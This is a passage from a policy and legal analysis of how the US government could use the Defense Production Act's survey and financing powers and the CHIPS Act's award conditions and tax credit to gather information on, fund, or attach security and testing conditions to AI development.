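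This is the closest of the older surveys to what an official might want to ask an AI developer. Commerce has used section 705 to ask companies how they protect sensitive systems and what has gone wrong, as well as how much they can produce. But this survey's purpose was closely connected to defense and critical infrastructure, and companies only had to describe their equipment and practices, not remove anything. Congress passed a separate law in 2020 to get Huawei and ZTE equipment out of American networks, and offered smaller carriers money to replace it.

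### The chip shortage and the voluntary alternative

In September 2021, after a chip shortage had shut down car factories, Commerce published a voluntary request for information from chipmakers and their customers. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at the time that the administration was considering using the DPA to get the data if companies withheld it.

More than 150 companies responded, including nearly all the major chip producers and carmakers. The U.S. Department of Commerce found that median demand among buyers was as much as 17 percent higher than in 2019. Typical inventories had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021, according to *Chip armageddon reveals how terrifyingly fragile the U.S. supply chain actually is* (Leonhardt, 2022). Most chip factories were already running at more than 90 percent of capacity, so the department concluded that the country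 needed more of them. Congress passed the CHIPS Act in the summer of 2022.

The voluntary request produced results in about four months, whereas BIS usually takes 12 to 18 months from a formal request to a final report. It also suited a largely foreign supply chain, since some of the relevant companies might have qualified for an exemption from a compulsory survey. But companies could leave things out. Raimondo told reporters that in a few instances the department "didn't really get what we needed" and would go "company by company" to obtain it (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*). The threat of compulsion may have encouraged companies to respond, but chipmakers and carmakers also had an interest in explaining a shortage that was hurting them.

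### A survey of 3D printing, November 2026

Commerce still uses its power to compel survey responses for ordinary industrial questions. On 16 November 2026 it began sending notices for a survey of roughly 500 organisations involved in 3D printing (additive manufacturing). The Pentagon wants to print more spare parts and weapon components, but each part needs approval of its raw material, the machine's calibration, the software and the final shape. This testing can take years, and its cost burdens small suppliers most.

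According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), the survey covers capital spending, how heavily companies use their machines, supplies of metal powder and other materials, and software. Individual answers are confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department plan to use the combined results to set common standards for approving parts and to decide where to invest.

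Most of these inquiries concern supply and capacity, and Commerce has normally conducted each one only once. The Institute for Law & AI therefore considers it unusual to require companies to report "on an ongoing basis". But section 705 does not limit the government to one set of questions, and its references to "reports" and "the keeping of such records" seem to allow a continuing duty.

### The Fourth Amendment

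A company can also invoke the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, to resist a demand. But courts are far more lenient about official requests for business records than about police searches. An agency needs neither a warrant nor suspicion of wrongdoing to demand records.

The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), which the Supreme Court decided seven months before Truman signed the DPA. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report on how they were complying with an earlier ruling about their pricing. Justice Jackson, writing for the Court, upheld the order. He held that an agency may demand corporate information if it has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The government could even act out of "official curiosity". But Jackson warned that an inquiry could exceed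 the agency's power if it were too sweeping and too unrelated to its proper subject. Later decisions add that compliance must not be unreasonably burdensome.

A questionnaire that takes 8 to 14 hours to complete would easily meet this standard, but a demand for every internal message at an AI company might not. Because the agency must also have authority to make the inquiry, a constitutional challenge would depend partly on the disputed question of what counts as administering the DPA. A corporation cannot refuse to answer because it might incriminate itself, since the privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals.

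Physical inspections are harder to justify. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter the private areas of a business without consent. The main exception is for industries with a history of close regulation, such as liquor and firearms, and AI development has no such history. Section 705 mentions inspecting "premises or property", but officials would probably need a warrant to inspect a data centre without the owner's consent. They could get one without suspecting a crime if they had a neutral plan for choosing which sites to inspect.

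A company should also have a chance to object before it is punished. The Court established this for hotels in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about police demands to see guest registers. A subpoena under section 705 gives a company that chance, because the government must go to court to enforce it. Commerce's regulations also allow criminal penalties for willfully ignoring the survey itself, but a prosecutor who skipped the subpoena would have a weaker case.

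### Facts that nobody has yet

Many companies did not know the answers to the legacy chip survey's questions, a problem that a subpoena cannot solve. BIS can put the same questions to their suppliers, but it has little power to compel answers from a foreign chip factory with no American presence.

AI developers may not know whether a model has dangerous abilities because nobody has run the test. The surveys of telephone networks, chips and 3D printing asked for facts that companies already had or could compile, and sometimes for a forecast, but did not require anyone to conduct an experiment. A government lawyer could argue that the power to require a report on a model's dangerous abilities implies a power to require the tests behind it. But section 705 covers obtaining information, keeping records and inspecting property, and ordering new research would require a considerably broader reading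 of those words. The section also gives officials no clear power to make a developer publish its results, since it is about giving information to the government.

Commerce could more safely ask a developer for the results of every test it has already run. But a developer that had run none could truthfully say so, which would give companies that wanted to avoid awkward disclosures a reason to test less.

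## Federal money for production capacity, from the pandemic to 2026

A survey under section 705 can show that the country is short of a product. Title III of the DPA lets the government finance factories to make more of it, through loan guarantees, loans and purchases.

### Guarantees, loans and purchases

Under section 301, a private bank lends the money and a federal agency promises to cover the loss if the borrower defaults. The President must first determine that the loan supports something essential to the national defense, that the borrower cannot get credit on reasonable terms without the guarantee, and that the borrower will probably repay. The borrower must also put up security worth at least 20 percent of the loan. The President does not have to make these determinations during a declared national emergency.

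Under section 302, the government lends the money itself. Borrowers can include nonprofit research corporations and providers of critical infrastructure, but only if private lenders will not offer reasonable terms. The statute requires formal findings for a direct loan only during an emergency, the opposite of its rule for guarantees. For both loans and guarantees, Congress must first pass an appropriation that covers the expected cost and limits the total lending.

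In May 2020 Trump gave the US International Development Finance Corporation, an agency that normally invests in poorer countries, the power to make pandemic loans. Its best-known proposal was to lend Eastman Kodak $765 million to make drug ingredients. The agency put the loan on hold within weeks, after questions arose about trading in Kodak's shares.

Section 303 is the most flexible of the three. Under it, the President can buy a product or commit to buying it later, so that a company can build a factory knowing it has a customer. He can also pay for "the development of production capabilities", speed up the use of emerging technologies in security programmes, and install government-owned equipment in private factories. In 2025 the Pentagon relied on section 303 to buy shares in a mining company, although the section does not explicitly mention shares. The section also allows subsidies,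 but only for domestically produced materials, for example to keep a high-cost mine open, so they would not cover a data centre's running costs.

Before signing a section 303 contract, the President must make the three findings required for a presidential determination. Since 2014, he has had to make them personally and in writing, with an explanation.

If the government's total outstanding support for one shortfall would exceed $50 million, the President must notify the House and Senate committees responsible for the Act and wait 30 days. For section 303, Congress must also pass a law authorising the larger amount. Under earlier versions of the limit, Congress allowed up to $106 million in 2002 for radiation-hardened electronics, which are chips built to keep working in space or near a nuclear explosion, and raised the figure to $200 million a year later. In 2009 it allowed $85 million for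 high-purity beryllium, a metal used in weapons.

A President can waive nearly all of these requirements (the findings, the notice to Congress and the $50 million limit) during a national emergency, or if he personally finds that a shortfall would "severely impair national defense capability". Presidents have done so fairly regularly, according to the Congressional Research Service in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which cites examples from both Biden and Trump. Even with a waiver, a provision that Congress added in 2023 requires the agency to report to Congress within 30 days of acting, justify its use of the Act and describe the financial terms.

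### The DPA Fund

The money for Title III sits in a Treasury account called the Defense Production Act Fund, which the Secretary of Defense manages. These funds do not expire unless Congress sets a date, but the balance carried past the end of a fiscal year is capped at $750 million, and any excess goes back to the Treasury. The cap excludes money that Congress appropriated during that year and money that the government has already committed by contract. Congress can therefore provide more than $750 million, but agencies that are slow to commit the money may lose some of it. In March 2020, Congress suspended the cap for two years.

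Title III used to be a small program. Congress put $952 million into the Fund over the decade from fiscal 2010 to 2019, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for DPA activities since fiscal 2020. Of this, $10 billion came from the 2021 pandemic relief law, which agencies could also spend under other parts of the Act. The rest came from the 2020 pandemic law ($1 billion), a 2022 law on aid to Ukraine ($600 million), the Inflation Reduction Act ($500 million) and the 2025 budget law ($1 billion). Those five sums add up to $13.1 billion, so the total including annual defense appropriations must be higher.

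For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion, more than twice the total for the previous seven years. The request included $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. However, *Trump's DPA Play*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that $30 billion of the request depends on a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The remaining $400 million or so is closer to what Congress normally provides.

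### From masks to refineries

The pandemic money was meant for medical supplies such as masks, test kits and vaccine materials, but the Pentagon used much of its $1 billion in 2020 funding to support defense contractors that the pandemic had hurt. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Biden administration used Title III to expand production of munitions and strategic materials.

Biden also used the Act for climate policy. In June 2022 he issued determinations covering solar panels, heat pumps, insulation, equipment for making hydrogen, and transformers and other grid components. In November 2023 the Energy Department awarded $169 million from the Inflation Reduction Act to support heat pump factories. The administration argued that dependence on imported energy was a security risk. Some members of Congress objected that the Defense Production Act was not meant for this.

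The Defense Production Act's use closest to AI came in March 2023, when Biden determined that printed circuit boards and advanced packaging were essential to the national defense. Advanced packaging joins processors and memory into a single unit, and it has been one of the main bottlenecks in making AI chips. The awards that followed were small for the chip industry. Calumet Electronics, a Michigan manufacturer, received about $40 million to make circuit boards and the bases on which companies mount chips. The Pentagon mainly wanted to secure parts for weapons, and the money came with no conditions about AI.

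On 20 April 2026 Trump issued five determinations on energy, covering coal, natural gas, petroleum, the electricity grid and large-scale energy infrastructure. All five waived the usual requirements, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers* (2026), and relied on a national energy emergency he had declared in January 2025.

The coal determination, the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-08* (2026), mentions AI. Trump wrote that without enough coal power the country would lack the stable electricity needed for military bases, industrial expansion and "emerging technologies, such as artificial intelligence". He cited AI's demand for power as a reason to support coal plants, but did not mention data centres or propose funding AI facilities.

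The grid determination, the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026), does not mention AI, but it covers transformers, substations and circuit breakers, all of which data centres need. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026), on large-scale energy, does not mention AI either, but it is much more open-ended, covering site preparation, early-stage financing and "enabling infrastructure". An official could probably use it for a power plant that serves a data centre, but using it for the data centre itself would be hard to justify because the determination is about energy.

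When these determinations came out, the Energy Department had not named any projects or funding, according to ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*. It has since started drawing on the $1 billion from the 2025 budget law:

| Announced in 2026 | Project | Maximum support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | Work on 13 coal-fired power plants | $425 million |
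| June | Export terminal for coal and other goods in Oakland, California | $75 million |
| October | Transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million |
| October | Constitution Pipeline, carrying natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |
| October | Oil refineries | $150 million |

The June figures come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity*. The department announced the refinery money on 22 October, before it had finished choosing recipients, in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The same day, Trump signed another petroleum determination, this time directed to the Secretary of War. It also waived the usual requirements and set no spending total, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Secretary of War to Support U.S. Petroleum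 Capacity* (2026).

### The argument over energy spending

Energy Secretary Chris Wright defends the coal money as a way to strengthen energy security and supply chains, and expects the refinery money to lower fuel prices. The National Mining Association's *NMA Statement on Presidential Determination on Coal Supply Chains and Baseload Power* makes a similar case for coal, citing the growing power needs of the military and AI. This argument has some basis in the statute, which defines national defense to include energy production and designates energy as a strategic and critical material.

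Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes the Act as "a piggy bank of sorts" and reports that the October announcements came as Republican candidates faced contested elections. A congressman in a toss-up race joined the announcement of the pipeline money, and Vice President Vance announced support for a Texas refinery while campaigning for a Senate candidate. This overlap with the campaigns raises doubts about whether national defense was the main reason for choosing the projects, though it does not make them illegal.

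Grabow complains more broadly that administrations of both parties have used the Act to subsidise industries they favour. The Act can also fill gaps left by other programmes. *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that the Energy Department used it for grid upgrades as a Biden-era infrastructure grant was running out.

The Federation of American Scientists considers support for grid equipment crucial, because transformers and circuit breakers are scarce and the country relies heavily on imports. But it calls the large-scale energy determination a catch-all, and doubts that the department has the staff and money to pursue all five determinations at once. Analysts and trade groups told S&P Global (2026) that the effects on the energy industry were uncertain and subject to legal challenges.

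The case for funding grid equipment seems much stronger than the case for funding a coal export terminal. Biden and Trump disagreed about most energy policy, but both found that the country could not make enough transformers. Exporting more coal seems less likely to relieve a shortage at home, although the department argues that it would help allies. A waiver removes the need for findings, however, so spending can go ahead even when the case for it is weak. A President who wanted to fund AI security could cite many precedents for reading "national defense" broadly, but a successor could drop the project just as easily.

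### Infrastructure that could make AI safer

Electricity would be the easiest to fund because the determinations already exist. However, more power mostly lets developers train and run more models, which does not make those models safer. Funding electricity would help only if the government attached safety or security duties to the power it supplied.

Secure hardware would fit Title III better. Chips can keep a model encrypted while it runs, reveal tampering, or help verify their own location. Radiation-hardened electronics are a precedent, because the government needed chips that ordinary customers had little reason to buy. If commercial buyers will not pay extra for tamper-resistant AI chips, a federal purchase commitment could give a manufacturer a reason to develop them. There is less need for federal money if large cloud companies already want these features.

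Facilities where outsiders can test models for dangerous abilities would be harder to fund under the Act. A nonprofit testing organisation might qualify for a section 302 loan, but it would struggle to repay one unless developers or the government paid for its tests. The government could pay for a testing service under section 303 if officials tied it to defense, for instance by having it test models that the military plans to use. The President must also consider whether a supplier will remain viable after the support ends, and a testing centre with no regular customers would not remain viable.

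The better-known proposals for secured data centres do not depend on Title III. In 2024 researchers at RAND, a think tank, described five levels of security for AI developers. They concluded that companies could not yet reach the highest level, which is meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, has argued for combining faster permits and other federal help for data centres with stronger security requirements. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use and new technical standards for them.

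The Biden administration tried to use land instead of money as an incentive. In January 2025 Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites to AI companies, which would pay for their own data centres and accept security and testing requirements. The companies had capital but had trouble finding sites with enough power, so the government could set these conditions without a large appropriation. Trump revoked the order that July.

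### A $400 million secured data centre

Suppose the Pentagon wants to help an AI developer build a $400 million data centre that can resist state hackers. The developer would run frontier models there, and government testers could examine them. The budget might cover the building and several thousand advanced chips, which is enough for running and testing models but small for training the largest ones.

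Officials would first have to connect the project to national defense. This would be fairly easy if the military planned to use the models. It would be harder if the only purpose was to stop foreign spies from stealing a commercial model, although officials could argue that they were protecting critical infrastructure.

They would then have to fit the data centre into one of the Act's categories. The Act defines "industrial resources" to include services and processes needed for a modern defense industrial base, so secure computing could plausibly qualify. The domestic-source requirement could be harder to meet. A supplier of a critical technology item must do substantially all of the work in the United States or Canada, and buy substantially all of its components from businesses that do the same. A data centre full of Taiwanese chips might fail that test. A section 303 waiver would not help,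 since it does not change the Act's definitions. Officials would probably describe the project as a computing service to avoid the problem.

A loan or guarantee would probably be the wrong tool, because a large developer can usually borrow privately. Smith (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* that Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of roughly $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a single data centre campus in Ohio. A small start-up might meet the credit test, but it would then have to persuade the government that it could repay. The Pentagon would do better to use section 303 to pay for part of the construction or to promise to buy secure computing time once the data centre opened.

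The President would next have to make the three findings. The hardest to justify is that industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply the product in time, since companies are arranging data centre deals hundreds of times larger than this one. It would be more convincing if it covered only what the market was not supplying, such as protection against state hackers or separate rooms for government testers. That might cut the federal share well below $400 million. To find that federal support is the best option, the President would have to compare it with alternatives, such as an ordinary defense contract or a secure facility at a national laboratory.

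At $400 million, the project would be eight times the $50 million limit, so the President would have to notify Congress, wait 30 days and get a law passed. He could instead waive these steps along with the findings. The statute allows a waiver "during a period of national emergency" and does not require the emergency to concern the product being funded. Trump could try to rely on the energy emergency, perhaps by citing the data centre's need for power. It would be safer to make a separate finding that a lack of secure computing would severely impair national defense.

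The project would then need funding. Section 303 lets the government make purchases without regard to many other laws, but not the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. The 2025 budget law did not restrict its $1 billion to energy, although the White House and Republican lawmakers had fossil fuel projects in mind. Subtracting the maximum amounts in the table leaves at most $258 million, and the Pentagon's share purchase in the mining company may have used some of that. The project would therefore probably need a new appropriation. A purchase commitment would not avoid this need, because the Defense Production Act counts contingent liabilities as obligations against the Fund.

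Some of a new appropriation might return to the Treasury if the Pentagon spent two years negotiating the contract, because the uncommitted money would count towards the $750 million cap. Title III also does not exempt the project from local zoning rules, and a federal grant could trigger an environmental review that a privately funded building would avoid.

Opponents would have trouble stopping the project in court. Taxpayers generally cannot sue over how the federal government spends money. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court held that courts could not review how a President uses discretion granted by a statute. A competitor that lost the contract might have a better claim, but that claim would probably be about the fairness of the award.

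The safety requirements would go into the contract. Section 303 allows purchases on whatever terms the President considers necessary, so the Pentagon could ask for independent security audits, access for government testers and prompt reports of attempted theft. The requirements would apply only to what the contract covered, and a purchase commitment could last no more than ten years.

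## The CHIPS Act and its conditions, 2022 to 2024

In 2023 the Commerce Department began attaching conditions to subsidies on a far larger scale, under the CHIPS Act. Congress had created the subsidy programme in the defense authorisation act for fiscal 2021 but did not fund it until August 2022. The programme's rules start at section 4651 of title 15 of the U.S. Code.

### The money and its legal forms

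The 2022 law provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, according to NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Launches Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2023). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of Commerce that runs the programme. The smaller funds appear in BGR's *CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 Summary*, a lobbying firm's guide:

| Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Building and equipping factories | $39 billion |
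| Research and development | $11 billion |
| Defense fund | $2 billion |
| International technology security and innovation | $500 million |
| Workforce and education | $200 million |

The defense fund helps turn laboratory designs into chips the military can use. The CHIPS Act also paid for Secure Enclave, a Pentagon programme that awarded Intel about $3 billion to secure a supply of advanced military chips.

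Commerce can support a factory through a grant, a cooperative agreement (a grant in which the agency stays involved in the work), or an "other transaction" (an agreement exempt from many of the usual federal rules on grants and contracts). It can also lend money or guarantee a private loan. In the first funding notice, NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023), Commerce offered up to $38.22 billion in direct funding and up to $75 billion in loans and guarantees. The total for loans and guarantees can exceed the whole appropriation because the federal budget counts only their expected cost to the government.

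Foreign companies can apply for funding, but they must spend the money in the United States. An award above $3 billion for one project requires certification to Congress that it is necessary for national security. TSMC and Micron each received $2.9 billion for a single factory, just under that threshold.

### Conditions in the statute

To be eligible under the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives*, a company must have been offered a state or local incentive, make commitments to workers and the community, and have a workable plan to run the factory without further subsidy. It must also identify the chips it will make and the customers, or types of customer, that will buy them, and plan for supply-chain security risks. Commerce must then find that the project serves the country's economic and national security interests.

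A company may not spend its award on dividends or on buying back its own shares. This restricts only the federal money, so a company could spend the award on a factory and use the cash this freed up for buybacks.

Under the Act's guardrails, neither a recipient nor its corporate group may materially expand chipmaking capacity in China or another country of concern for ten years after an award. The statute exempts existing factories that make legacy chips (for logic chips, the 28-nanometre generation or older) and new legacy capacity that mainly serves the local market. A recipient must also return the full award if it knowingly does joint research with a foreign entity of concern, or licenses technology to one, after Commerce has warned it that the technology raises national security concerns.

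In September 2023, Commerce issued a rule defining a material expansion as an increase of more than 5 percent in a factory's capacity through a new cleanroom, production line or other physical space, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST CHIPS Program Office Finalizes Material Expansion Scope in CHIPS Act Funding*. A Chinese factory making 100,000 wafers a month could add space for 5,000 more. More productive tools in the existing space would apparently not count as expansion. A legacy factory can grow by nearly 10 percent before it loses its exemption, and a new legacy factory must put at least 85 percent of its output, by value, into products used in the host country.

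In December 2023 Commerce amended the definition to clarify that it also covers new factories (Federal Register's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023)). In its *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade group, had asked for flexibility to continue ordinary business. Commerce made some concessions. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reports that the final rule allows joint research on technical standards and research that involves only a company's own employees.

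A recipient must notify Commerce of a planned expansion even if it believes an exception applies. Commerce has 90 days to decide whether the plan breaks the agreement. If the plan does, the company has 45 days to prove that it has dropped it. If the company fails to do so, Commerce must recover the full award. Commerce can also negotiate measures to reduce the security risk and let the plan go ahead.

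### Conditions that Commerce added

The Biden administration used the February 2023 notice to pursue several further goals:

| Condition | Who it applied to | Closest support in the statute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plan for workers' access to childcare | Applicants for more than $150 million in direct funding | The required commitments to workers |
| A share of unexpectedly high profits | Recipients of more than $150 million | Commerce's power to set the amount and type of each award |
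| Disclosure of plans for share buybacks over five years, with preference for those that forgo them | All applicants | The ban on spending the award itself on buybacks |
| Support for the CHIPS research programme | All applicants, as an expectation | The aim of strengthening American leadership in chips |
| A climate and environmental plan | All applicants | No specific provision |

A company's childcare plan could subsidise workers' childcare or use existing providers instead of including a nursery at the factory. Commerce justified the plan as a way to expand employment for economically disadvantaged people, which the statute explicitly mentions. It also encouraged, but did not require, renewable energy and labour agreements covering whole construction projects.

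The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025) classes profit sharing as an administrative requirement of the programme and the ban on using funds for buybacks as a statutory one. A third category covers requirements from other laws, such as environmental review and clean air rules. Critics of "CHIPS conditions" often fail to distinguish these categories, although Commerce could drop only the administrative requirements, which it added itself, without going back to Congress.

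### Profit sharing on a $1 billion award

Commerce based the size of each award on the company's own financial projections. This gave applicants a reason to forecast low profits, since a project that looked unprofitable would seem to need a larger subsidy. Profit sharing, which Commerce calls "upside sharing", was meant to discourage this by making a company pay if its project did much better than forecast.

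The basic formula is:

payment = the smaller of (share × cash flow above the threshold) and (75% × award)

Each agreement set its own threshold and share. Among the 27 projects with such agreements, the median first threshold was $7.7 billion and the median share was 22 percent, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025). Applying these to a $1 billion award, and treating the agreement as having a single threshold, gives the following results:

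| Project's total cash flow | Amount above threshold | 22% of that amount | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $7 billion | None | None | None |
| $9.7 billion | $2 billion | $440 million | $440 million |
| $12.7 billion | $5 billion | $1.1 billion | $750 million |

The cap takes effect once the project has earned about $3.4 billion above the threshold. The company keeps all earnings beyond that point, so it always retains at least $250 million of its award. The payments carry no interest in this simple version and might come a decade after the award, so they would be worth less than their face value. At a discount rate of 5 percent, $750 million paid ten years later is worth about $460 million at the time of the award.

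Intel's agreement measured each project's cumulative free cash flow before debt payments. The duty to share profits from a project lasted until the end of the ninth fiscal year after the one in which its return became positive. GAO reports that Commerce generally did not expect to collect anything, because it had set the thresholds well above projected profits. The high thresholds fit the aim of getting honest forecasts, but they made profit sharing unlikely to recover much money for taxpayers.

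### How an award binds a company

Commerce and an applicant first signed a nonbinding preliminary memorandum of terms. Commerce then examined the applicant's finances, security and environmental plans before negotiating the final agreement. It chose 40 projects at 19 companies from 103 applications.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing for investors, describes one of the largest agreements. In November 2024 Commerce promised Intel up to $7.8 billion for factories in four states, plus $65 million for workforce training. Commerce would reimburse Intel as it reached milestones. Some milestones concerned construction and wafer production, and others required Intel to develop new manufacturing processes and win outside customers for its factories.

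Intel also agreed to spend at least $35 billion on research in the United States from 2024 to 2028, and to accept limits on dividends, share repurchases and the sale of its factory business. These terms show how far a negotiated award can go beyond the conditions listed in the statute, at least when they help keep the subsidised factories in business.

GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) describes three kinds of deadline in CHIPS Act agreements. Missing an "anticipated completion date" has no direct financial penalty. If a company misses a milestone's "due date", it loses the payment tied to that milestone. If it misses the "clawback date" for the whole project, Commerce can demand the return of money it has already paid. Commerce can also suspend payments, add conditions or terminate an agreement after a serious breach.

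Paying in arrears protects the government better than clawback, because withholding money is easier than recovering it from a company that has spent it. By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, about 42 percent of its direct awards. Companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones, all before their due dates, but nine other milestones were past their anticipated dates.

A contractual condition lasts only as long as both parties want to keep it. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Commerce amended agreements with 14 companies. Nine accepted changes to their workforce terms, including the removal of childcare requirements. Commerce also released Intel from its remaining milestones and from profit sharing when it converted the company's award into shares. A later administration could negotiate away an AI safety term in the same way, without a vote in Congress.

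### Whether the extra conditions caused delays

Commerce announced its first final CHIPS Act award in September 2024, about 25 months after the act passed. Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, had argued in April 2023 that the Biden administration was loading too many goals onto one subsidy, a habit he called "everything-bagel liberalism". TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, said some of the conditions were unacceptable. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo replied that chip companies could not find enough workers without drawing more women into the industry, and that childcare would help companies recruit them.

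Workers were in short supply. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025, blaming a lack of people who could install the specialised equipment. But childcare would have done little in the short run to increase the number of engineers with that experience.

The dates in the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) allow a rough test of whether the conditions delayed awards. Ten companies received more than $150 million in direct funding, the threshold for the childcare and profit-sharing requirements. They waited a median of 187 days between the preliminary memorandum and the final award, compared with 139 days for the nine companies below the threshold. However, larger projects are more complicated to finance and review, so the conditions may explain little of the gap. BAE Systems waited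 longest, 350 days, for a $36 million award that was too small to trigger either requirement. The comparison also leaves out the time applicants spent preparing their plans before the preliminary memorandum.

Companies gave various reasons for postponing construction. TSMC cited uncertainty over federal funding for its second Arizona factory, and trade press reports suggested that slow awards also delayed Samsung in Texas. These accounts support the complaint that the process was slow, but not the narrower claim that childcare or climate plans slowed it. Intel attributed its Ohio factory's delay partly to market demand, and Micron's New York project faced labour shortages and questions about wetlands.

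In October 2024 Congress exempted several kinds of CHIPS projects from federal environmental review, including those that had started construction by the end of that year. Neither the CHIPS Act nor the funding notice had imposed the review requirement. The Congressional Research Service thinks fewer award criteria might speed up application reviews, though with some loss of accountability.

Later events do not settle the argument either. The Trump administration dropped some of the social conditions, but twelve companies with preliminary agreements still lacked final awards in June 2026. Two of them, Bosch and Powerex, had received theirs by mid-July. The administration was also renegotiating old awards and seeking shares in companies, which could itself have caused delays. Klein's criticism seems right as a warning about adding goals to a programme that needs to move fast, but there is little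 evidence that any particular condition was the main cause of delay.

### The investment tax credit

The CHIPS Act also created a tax credit, in section 48D of the tax code, for companies that build factories for chips or chipmaking equipment. The credit originally covered 25 percent of a qualifying investment. A company claims it from the Internal Revenue Service and can receive cash if it owes too little tax to use the credit. The company does not have to compete for an award, submit a childcare plan or share its profits, and the total amount available is not capped.

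Foreign entities of concern cannot claim the tax credit, and a company that expands in China may have to repay it. Orrick's *CHIPS Act* (2022), a law firm's guide, describes these expansion limits as generally similar, but not identical, to those on grants.

The tax credit is usually worth more than a grant. Commerce expected most direct awards to cover 5 to 15 percent of a project's capital costs. On a $10 billion factory, that would be $500 million to $1.5 billion, while a 25 percent credit on the same spending would be $2.5 billion. (Some costs, such as land, do not qualify.) In 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35 percent, which added $1 billion in this example. The increase alone could match a typical grant, and it made a grant with unwelcome terms easier to refuse.

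Unless Congress extends it, the credit is available only for projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026. Construction can continue after the deadline.

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to support extending the CHIPS Act tax credit to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment such as transformers. As of July 2026, the credit still covered only chips and the equipment for making them, according to the Congressional Research Service. A 35 percent credit on a $50 billion data centre campus would cost $17.5 billion, nearly half of what the CHIPS Act provided for all factory subsidies. The argument for subsidising data centres is also weaker than for chip factories, because American companies are already building data centres on a very large scale.

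If Congress extended the credit, it could require claimants to meet security standards or let government testers examine their models. Those terms would apply to every developer that claimed the credit, a much broader group than a negotiated award can cover. But Congress would have to write the conditions itself, because the tax authorities could not add AI safety duties on their own.

### The research programme and secure chips

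The $11 billion for research was meant to fund four programmes. The largest was the National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities would share laboratories and test new designs. The others covered advanced packaging, NIST's own measurement work, and up to three manufacturing institutes. NIST planned to give one institute up to about $285 million over five years.

Commerce chose a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run the technology center and awarded it $7.4 billion. Natcast signed up 200 companies and academic institutions as members and planned a prototyping facility in Arizona, a design center, and a laboratory in New York for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on advanced chips. Commerce cancelled the award in August 2025, after deciding that Natcast had been created unlawfully, and now plans to run the center itself.

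The research programme could have supported AI rules by developing chips that are harder to steal, misuse or smuggle. In 2024 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building mechanisms into AI chips that could enforce export rules or help verify how owners use the chips. They wanted NIST to coordinate the research and help find funding for it.

Location verification is one of the simpler ideas. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs a reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

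maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Network delays make the estimate less precise, but they can only make the chip seem farther away. A chip in China could not fake a fast reply from Texas unless someone had extracted its key and moved it to a device in Texas. The method therefore depends on hardware that protects the key against tampering.

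The statute offers some support for this research. The technology center's required subjects include measurement "for security and supply chain verification", and section 4653 directs the Pentagon to form partnerships with companies to produce "measurably secure microelectronics". A project on tamper-resistant chips would fit either provision well. Research on detecting a dangerous training run would fit less easily, although Commerce could present it as work on secure computing.

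Funding research does not require anyone to use the results, and the decision to include a location feature would rest with chip designers such as Nvidia, which has no factory award, rather than manufacturers such as TSMC. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would instead require location verification on advanced chips subject to export controls.

Commerce could more easily use factory awards to improve the manufacturers' own security. Applicants already need plans to limit supply-chain risks and policies against counterfeit chips. Commerce could go modestly further by requiring better records of where finished AI chips go when they leave the factory, or better protection for the keys manufacturers put into them.

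### Safety terms for a chipmaker's customers

A much more ambitious condition would require a chipmaker to sell advanced AI chips only to customers that agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the government. The priorities in the 2023 notice included nothing like this. To impose it, Commerce would need statutory authority, a reasoned explanation, terms that respected constitutional rights, and a chipmaker willing to accept them.

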